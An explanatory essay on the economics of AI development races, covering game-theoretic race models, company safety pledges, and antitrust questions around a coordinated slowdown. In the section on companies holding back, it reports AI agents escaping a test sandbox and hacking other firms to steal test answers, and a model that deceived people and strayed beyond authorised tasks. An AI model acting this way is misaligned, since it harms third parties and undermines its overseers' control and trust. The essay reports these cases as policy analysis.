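The speed that rivals would choose jointly is best for their profits, but not necessarily for anyone else. If two drug companies agreed to develop a cure in two and a half years instead of nine months, both would be richer, but their patients would be right to object to the longer wait.

The committee for the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics describes two opposing effects in Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 growth model. An innovator who takes over a market counts all its profit as a gain, although part of that profit is only taken from the previous leader. This effect, called business stealing, tends to make research too fast. Innovators also don't count the benefits to later inventors and to customers, which tends to make research too slow. The market's speed can therefore be too high or too low.

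In the example, racing costs the two firms together an extra 0.24 in research and raises the present value of the discovery by about 8 percent of its total worth to society. The public therefore does better with the race than with the agreement if that total worth is more than about three times the prize. If it is ten times the prize, 0.68 is exactly the right speed. On Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2 percent, the average innovation is worth some 45 times its prize, and at that ratio even the racing firms are less than half as fast as they should be.

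According to the Nobel Prize committee, the available evidence clearly suggests that the economy as a whole grows more slowly than would be best for society, though some industries or firms may still spend too much on research because of business stealing.

All this weighs against a general policy of slowing races. When a technology is harmless, a government that made competitors develop it at the pace they would jointly choose would usually be enforcing a cartel against the public.

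### Does competition speed up research in practice?

The best-known test is *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), which Aghion and Howitt wrote with Bloom and others. It studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by profit margins, on the reasoning that strong competition keeps margins low.

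"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" found that innovation rose as competition increased from a low level, then fell beyond a certain point. Innovation peaked near the middle of the range, where firms kept about 5 percent of their sales as profit after paying for capital. Because a successful invention can itself raise profit margins, the study also used changes in competition that came from outside the firms, such as the privatisations of the Thatcher years and the European single market, and still found an inverted U.

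Their explanation combines the eager firms and discouraged followers of the race models. When two firms have equally good technology, tougher competition cuts the profit they make without innovating, so both have more reason to get ahead. For a firm that has fallen behind, tougher competition reduces the reward for catching up, so it does less research. As competition grows, more industries end up with a clear leader and a discouraged follower, and total research eventually falls.

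Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the inverted U. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, used data on American manufacturers and found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose. FORRT's replication database entry, *Competition and Innovation*, lists a 2011 article by Correa, who concluded that the original inverted U does not hold. *Competition and Innovation: An inverted-U relationship using Japanese industry data* reports the inverted U for its full sample from 1964 to 2006, but the pattern became fragile once the researchers let the relationship differ between decades and industries. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), objects that without the fitted line, the points in the original graph look like a curve that rises and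 then flattens out rather than falls.

Basing policy on the exact shape of this curve would be unwise. Gilbert's earlier survey supports only a looser conclusion. He found little evidence that monopoly promotes new products, and some evidence that innovation thrives in more competitive markets.

None of these studies tests the patent-race model directly. They compare profit margins with patents across whole industries, whereas the model is about how fast particular firms pursue one prize. Margins also measure competition in selling, which Dasgupta and Stiglitz expected to discourage innovation, and are a poor guide to how many laboratories are pursuing the same discovery. The finding closest to the AI race is that British industries whose firms had similar technology, as measured by productivity, innovated more at every level of competition, and their innovation responded more strongly when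 competition changed. Frontier AI development looks much more like those industries than like ones with a settled leader.

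## What changes when speed raises the risk of disaster for everyone?

In a patent race, a firm that goes too fast wastes money on research. With some technologies, its haste may also cause a disaster that ruins its rivals and harms people outside the race. Every firm then has a selfish reason to be careful, because a disaster would end its own profits too. But a firm that thinks only of its profits ignores the danger its speed creates for everyone else. This ignored danger is called the hazard externality. Whether firms still go too fast depends on how strong their selfish reason to be careful is.

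### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

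A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, not even its own, because nobody yet knows how hard the problem is. If n teams choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where it wins, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain has shrunk to the cost, at

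s = μ/(en)

or they choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams make the race more dangerous. Each is less likely to win, so it worries less about the disaster it might cause, while a shortcut improves its chances as much as before.

Knowledge also makes the race more dangerous in this model. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

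| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak will gamble, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety just enough to stay ahead of the second team, so the danger is greatest when the two are close in capability.

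Lower enmity makes the race safer. When enmity (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster for five teams that know nothing falls from 60 to 20 percent. Enmity works here like the gap between what the winner and loser get in a patent race, which also shrinks when the loser gets a share of the prize.

Although adding teams generally increases the danger, it can reduce it if skill matters much more than shortcuts and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take shortcuts.

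### Can fear of disaster hold rivals back?

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research, which neither firm controls, raises a safety threshold at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, disaster strikes with hazard rate λ and permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing at speed g, as fast as the threshold rises.

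A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both race, each firm's profit therefore grows by α − β a year, and if both pace, by g(α − β). With an interest rate r and a constant hazard above the threshold, one dollar of current yearly profit is worth

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace for ever
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race for ever

Pacing is worth more than racing when the hazard λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, profits grow by 4 percent a year in a race and 2 percent with pacing, so both firms do better by pacing if the hazard is above 2 percent a year. At a hazard of 3 percent and an interest rate of 10 percent, pacing is worth 12.5 years of current profit and racing is worth 11.1.

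Both firms would gain if both slowed down, but they may not do so, because each has to consider what its rival will do. If the rival races anyway, slowing down achieves little. The danger depends on the more advanced firm, so a firm that is level with its rival can't reduce it by slowing down alone and would only fall behind. A firm in the lead can gain some safety until the rival catches up, but it loses more than it would in a joint slowdown. When both slow down, each loses some growth of its own but suffers less from the other's progress. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α. If α is 0.10, β is 0.06 and g is 0.5, that is 5 percent a year, compared with 2 percent in a joint slowdown.

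Fudenberg and Koh show that these two numbers divide the possible outcomes into three regions.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | What self-interested firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing only |
| 2% to 5% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing only |

In the middle region, pacing can last without government intervention, provided each firm can see what the other is doing. A firm that broke away would start a race and do worse than if it had kept pacing. But racing can also last, because if each firm expects the other to race, both will, and neither can end the race by slowing down alone. The firms here need confidence in each other, and a common rule is one way to provide it.

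Faster safety research helps by lowering both limits. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves them, from 2 and 5 percent to 1 and 2.5 percent, because racing then gains less over pacing. But starting late can make pacing impossible. If the technology is already ahead of safety, both firms would have to pause until safety catches up. At a hazard of 3 percent, they would accept a pause of up to about 2.6 years. If safety needed longer, both would race forever, because they would lose too much growth during the pause and remain in danger throughout it.

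These limits are also too high from the public's point of view. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they race at a 1 percent annual risk of disaster, even if the disaster would kill millions of people.

### Hidden progress

AI companies often have more capable models in-house than any they have released. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before each firm can see the other's progress, pacing becomes harder to sustain. A firm can race secretly during the delay and keep its lead even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

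With the numbers above and a hazard of 3 percent, firms still prefer pacing even if they see each other's progress nearly five years late. At 2.2 percent, they prefer it only if the delay is no more than ten months. The growth rates are invented, so the exact delays mean little, but firms that only slightly prefer pacing need to see each other's progress quickly. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

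A companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) covers firms that can stop development for good but not resume it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, development goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than a firm would take it if it wrongly assumed that its rival's technology would stand still. If firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, development can go further. When the danger is high compared with profits, each firm in the model wants to stop only if the other does, which leads to a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give up.

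Information about rivals reduces the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's models but increases it in *Racing to the Precipice*. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety once, so the only use it has for news that a rival is close is to choose less safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms keep adjusting, so they can also use information to catch cheats, which discourages cheating. AI companies keep adjusting too, so transparency is more likely to help than to harm, at least while they are trying to pace themselves. If they are racing anyway, news that a rival is close may still make them hurry.

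### Prize or shared danger?

In Gan's model, three laboratories pass through a "takeoff" that starts with AI that can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research, with safety fixed at 5 percent. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later stage less dangerous. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake. Arriving early helps win a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it, and a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

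| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it creates, but speed still helps to win the prize | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

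Two factors multiply to produce the gap between the first and last rows. Arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent of a laboratory's stake, of which 0.25 percent comes from getting the money sooner and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning the prize. The laboratory also bears only a third of the danger it adds, so it accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes about three times 2.75 percent, or 8.3 percent, of hazard. Under a common rule, no laboratory gains on another, and a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough.

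The causes multiply, so Gan's estimate of each one's importance depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest for the prize first, so that speed no longer affects it, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction achieved by the common rule. If each laboratory first has to count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the common rule's reduction. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

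This partly supports the claim that profit drives the race, since a smaller prize slows it. If the prize made up a quarter of what the laboratories have at stake instead of half, they would put about 8 percent of their compute into capability research. The takeoff would last 29 months, with a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. That is a large improvement, but a common rule achieves much more.

Devoting more compute to safety reduces the risk of catastrophe less than expected, because racing laboratories respond by going faster. If each laboratory had to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent, it would raise capability research to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed.

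None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. So the 18 months is an input, and only the comparison with 69 months is a result. If the racing takeoff takes 36 months instead, the common rule lengthens it to 84. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the rule lengthens the takeoff to about 48 months, and the contest accounts for an average of 44 percent of the gap instead of 65.

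The calculation fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because no strength of contest then makes laboratories choose the assumed 50 percent. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, which are below that threshold. Those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so the figure in the model should be higher, but the result still depends heavily on a danger nobody can measure. The calculation also omits customers' losses from delay and the public's losses in a catastrophe.

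### One careful company among many

When one of Gan's three laboratories alone adopts the pace set by the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three.

Rivals could also respond in the opposite way. For a small change in pace, they slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their stake and speed up if it is small. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more optimistic about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, a company that convincingly commits to more safety leads its competitors to slow down too, as they explain in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*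 (UChicago News). In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, a leader that slows down can bring about lasting pacing or just lose its lead, depending on how its rival means to respond. One company's restraint may therefore start a slowdown, but a government shouldn't count on it.

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each company divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more companies, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of companies, they all race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda puts it in UChicago News, a company "may as well participate", because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part.

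The number of competitors has a similar effect in Gan's model, although each new laboratory also brings its own compute. Two racing laboratories take 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four or five take 15 months, with an 81 percent chance. Apart from the exception in *Racing to the Precipice*, more rivals mean more danger in all these models. This creates a conflict for governments, because their competition authorities usually try to keep the number of rivals up.

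Limits on compute may backfire when there are few companies. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of companies is below the critical number, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous when it is above. Before rationing compute, a government would need to know whether the industry was above or below that number.

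In Gan's model, publishing all findings immediately would remove both the hazard externality and the contest for the prize. All laboratories would be advancing one shared technology, so each would weigh the whole danger against the whole delay. But published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The only danger it includes is AI escaping its developers' control, so it also omits the misuse of published findings.

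### When a safety rule does harm

If the danger is small enough, a rule that slows a race only delays something useful. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) tried to find when the danger is large enough to justify such a rule by simulating companies that imitate whichever strategy earns the most. A careless company works s times as fast as a careful one but loses everything with probability p.

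In a short race for a large prize, companies that are all careless finish s times as fast as companies that are all careful. If p is the probability that carelessness causes a disaster, their average reward per period is s(1 − p) times what careful companies get, so carelessness is better for the companies as a group as long as p is below 1 − 1/s. A single company has more to gain from carelessness than the group does, because against a careful rival it takes the whole prize instead of half. If it is equally likely to meet a careful or a careless rival, carelessness is its better choice as long as p is below 1 − 1/(3s).

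With s = 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between these limits, the companies become careless even though they would all do better by being careful, so a safety rule helps them. Above 78 percent they are careful without a rule, and below 33 percent a rule makes them worse off. With more companies, the upper limit rises and the range in which a rule helps widens. Han and colleagues also found that companies can be too careful when the prize is far away, in which case a government would do better to encourage risk-taking.

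The 33 percent figure counts only what the companies gain and lose, so it should not be treated as an acceptable level of danger. If a failure also harmed the public, a rule would be worthwhile at a much lower probability of failure. The same limits hold in a short race when the companies share the losses from a failure, but those losses still exclude any harm to the public.

For ordinary harms, competition can even improve safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbots, all built on one supplier's AI model, sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Such errors cost an agency money and damage its reputation. An agency that prevents them has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so competing agencies spend more on safety than would be best for their joint profits. The supplier may spend too little because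 it doesn't receive the full benefit. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes, in which one company's carelessness harms everyone, including itself.

All the arguments for delay also assume that time makes the technology safer. In Gan's model, if laboratories learn nothing from safety research, slowing down only means living longer with dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the laboratories. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the safety threshold keeps rising. If it stopped rising, pacing development to match it would mean halting development.

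Under most of these changes, rivals still go faster than they would jointly choose, as long as being first pays well and others bear part of the damage. The exceptions are when the danger is so great that fear alone restrains everyone, or so small that the firms would jointly choose speed anyway. It is also fairly certain that a common rule works better than one company's restraint, but how much better is uncertain. Whether transparency or limits on compute reduce the danger depends on details of the industry that nobody has measured well.

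### People and language models in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each as a company. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize, but a winner who had played unsafely might lose everything. The chance of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always played unsafely.

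Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people who disliked risk in general would play more safely. Neither prediction came true. They then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to their opponents. When the race was level and a player had just made a safe move, the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

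Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often, but this evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The rules may also have produced the effect, since only winners could suffer a setback and a player who expected to lose could expect no penalty for being careless. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful alone. The players also didn't endanger one another, and that mutual danger is what matters most in the models above.

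Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models from Google. Each model mostly repeated a few patterns of play, whereas people varied widely.

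The language models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Presenting the same game through a different story changed the model's rate of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points.

Pham and colleagues found that adding competitors had no consistent effect in races of three to five players. When the instructions did not describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When they described an executive who liked taking risks, it chose unsafe development more often in the lead, 63 percent of the time against 50 percent in last place.

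## Can rival companies slow down without the state?

The leading AI developers have promised in writing to hold back models that are too dangerous. These promises are voluntary, so the companies can change them, and several have done so to take their rivals into account.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards each level needed. If the models became dangerous faster than Anthropic could build the safeguards, the company would stop training more powerful ones until it had caught up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, soon had similar policies.

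In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy allowing it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then add little to the existing danger. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might follow its own protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones.

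OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

One reasonable argument for such clauses is that if one chatbot already helps people make a biological weapon, a second company prevents little harm by making its own refuse. But every company can use this argument. Once the least careful developer drops a safeguard, a second may lower its safeguards to just above that level, and a third can cite both as justification. OpenAI limits this decline by requiring its safeguards to stay ahead of the rival's, but careful companies would still be setting their standards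 by the least careful one.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to stop training unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. According to the magazine's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic now promises a delay only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This is consistent with the race models, in which a firm can slow down if it is clearly ahead but not if it is level with its rivals. But the leading developers are within months of one another, so Anthropic could seldom be sure that it was ahead. Nobody outside the company decides whether the conditions hold.

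### What the companies held back

Six weeks later Anthropic held back a model anyway. On 7 April it revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that, Axios reports, had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Two months later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had kept developing new models while it restricted access to Mythos Preview.

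OpenAI has done more to interrupt development itself. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). On 26 September Fortune reported that agents had escaped again and that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time.

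Two days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is the clearest case so far of a company holding back on its own in the AI race, because OpenAI gave up a scheduled product while its rivals remained free to release theirs. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

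Governments imposed some of the delays in 2026. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, for several weeks in the summer, and officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. These delays are evidence that governments can slow companies down, but they don't show whether companies would slow down by themselves.

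The Hugging Face incident also exposed a weakness in the written promises, because the company that would bear the cost of a pause decides whether its own rule requires one. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, the highest in its policy, until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm it.

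### From an option to a request

The same summer, people inside the companies began asking for a slowdown covering everyone. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that "it would be good for the world to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Semafor, a news site, linked the statement to Anthropic's finding that Claude now wrote 80 percent of the company's code and was becoming able to design its own successors. Axios reported that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a worldwide pause mechanism.

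The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed on 28 July. Its signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to back international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He gave this breakdown for the three largest groups, using staff numbers from LinkedIn.

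| | Share of staff who signed | Number who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 of about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 of about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 of about 10,200 |

These shares are small, but many of the signatories were senior, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, but SpaceX did not.

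The letter's careful wording helped to attract signatures. Signatories agreed that the world should be able to slow AI down, which is much easier than agreeing on when to do it. People could sign even if they thought it was too soon for a slowdown or doubted that AI might destroy humanity. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, complained that the letter understated the danger.

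On 12 September Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective." He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

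Amodei thought the pauses proposed in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own, so studying them revealed little about how a capable agent might go wrong. Current models do show such failures. He believed that an extra year or two of safety research before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

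His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

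Anthropic committed immediately, but only to the first step, admitting outside evaluators. Evaluators are valuable because firms that are trying to pace themselves need to see one another's progress, and banks already work with supervisors who sit among their staff. But a company can admit evaluators and still develop as fast as before. The limits on speed were in the second step, which no company could take alone.

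### Are the companies free to slow down?

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replied to such calls that the companies are free to slow down themselves. This is true of any single company. No law requires OpenAI to train a larger model next month, and it has already cancelled one, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Sacks also has a fair point about sincerity. A catastrophe would ruin the company that caused it, so executives who expected one soon would have a selfish reason to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, firms pace themselves without any rule once the danger from racing exceeds 5 percent a year. If Amodei believes that AI agents could take over the internet within a year, one might ask why Anthropic keeps building more capable ones.

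He may expect another company to build them anyway. If so, a company level with its rivals would lose its position by holding back and would remove only a small part of the danger, as the one careful laboratory does in Gan's model. Executives can therefore believe their own warnings and keep going, just as the hockey players kept playing without helmets. But executives who privately thought the danger small would act the same way, so their behaviour does not reveal whether they believe the warnings.

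Sacks's reply does not solve the problem, because the signatories were asking for a way to slow down together. A company could try to arrange this by promising to slow down if named rivals did the same. The company would not be bound if they refused, and the promise would remove their excuse for continuing. But such an offer may be illegal among companies that sell competing products.

### Why an agreement may break the law

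Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, forbids separate businesses from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The usual example is a cartel, a group of firms that agree to raise prices or produce less. An agreement to improve products more slowly can similarly harm customers by making them wait longer for better ones.

In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay equipment that reduces air pollution. The carmakers had agreed to share their patents and to introduce the equipment only together, which removed any reason to be first. They described this arrangement as cooperation on a public problem. They settled the case without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain one another.

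Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against its members competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would face the same objection, although a court might treat shared testing standards more leniently than a limit on progress.

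On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which makes a subscription worth less than it would otherwise be. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they want a court order against the agreement and damages of three times the loss they can prove. They want to represent paying subscribers to all four services nationwide.

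The plaintiffs argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public," and they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say Amodei's essay was the offer. He had written that the government would need to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," which they take as proof that he knew about the legal problem. Altman then said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

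This may not be enough. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have had to offer facts that make an agreement plausible, not just show that competitors acted alike. Lehane's statement helps them because it confirms that the companies were talking, but companies can discuss security tests without agreeing on how fast to develop. Musk's "Dario is right" contains no speed, date or penalty. The plaintiffs need to prove that the rivals agreed to slow down, and such an agreement is what supporters of pacing most want.

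According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, or object to them asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the law that competitors want would harm their rivals. The July letter is therefore safe, but companies would risk violating antitrust law if they carried out a slowdown together.

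Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from cooperating. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month for a service and a jury decides that a slowdown made it worth 5 percent less. The loss would be $600 million a year, and treble damages would come to $1.8 billion. A company's lawyers would probably advise against an agreement well before a court ruled. The companies may also wait a long time for a ruling, since a case filed in September is normally still in its opening stages in December.

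### The exemption they asked for

Congress began considering an answer before Amodei wrote his essay. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Bob Latta of Ohio offered in June, would exempt companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay for safety reasons. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, explicitly covers agreements to delay or limit training, development and release.

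Under the Senate bill, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they began, naming the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need its approval. The risks that qualify include help with biological weapons, loss of human control and AI that improves itself dangerously. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to make AI more dangerous overall.

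The purpose would be hard to prove. A joint delay almost always saves the companies money, so opponents could argue in every case that saving money was part of the purpose. The bill would also keep the companies' notices secret, so customers might never learn what their suppliers had agreed. The House text offers the companies less protection, because the exemption would lapse if the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decided they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition.

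Some support for an exemption has little to do with slowing down. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for one partly because American companies are not working together to stop Chinese laboratories from copying their models. In its endorsement, included in a July press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Google praises the chance to share information about threats and collaborate on standards. Easy copying is one of the main limits on AI profits, so a law that helped the leading companies resist it would be valuable to them even if they never slowed down.

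The Trump administration has been hostile to AI companies' request for permission to limit development among themselves. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek this permission while also asking for safety regulation (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging," business slang for protecting a company's profits from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). President Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy," although he signed voluntary safety commitments with AI companies on 29 September.

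Critics on the other side of politics agree about the motive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and want a different structure for safety talks.

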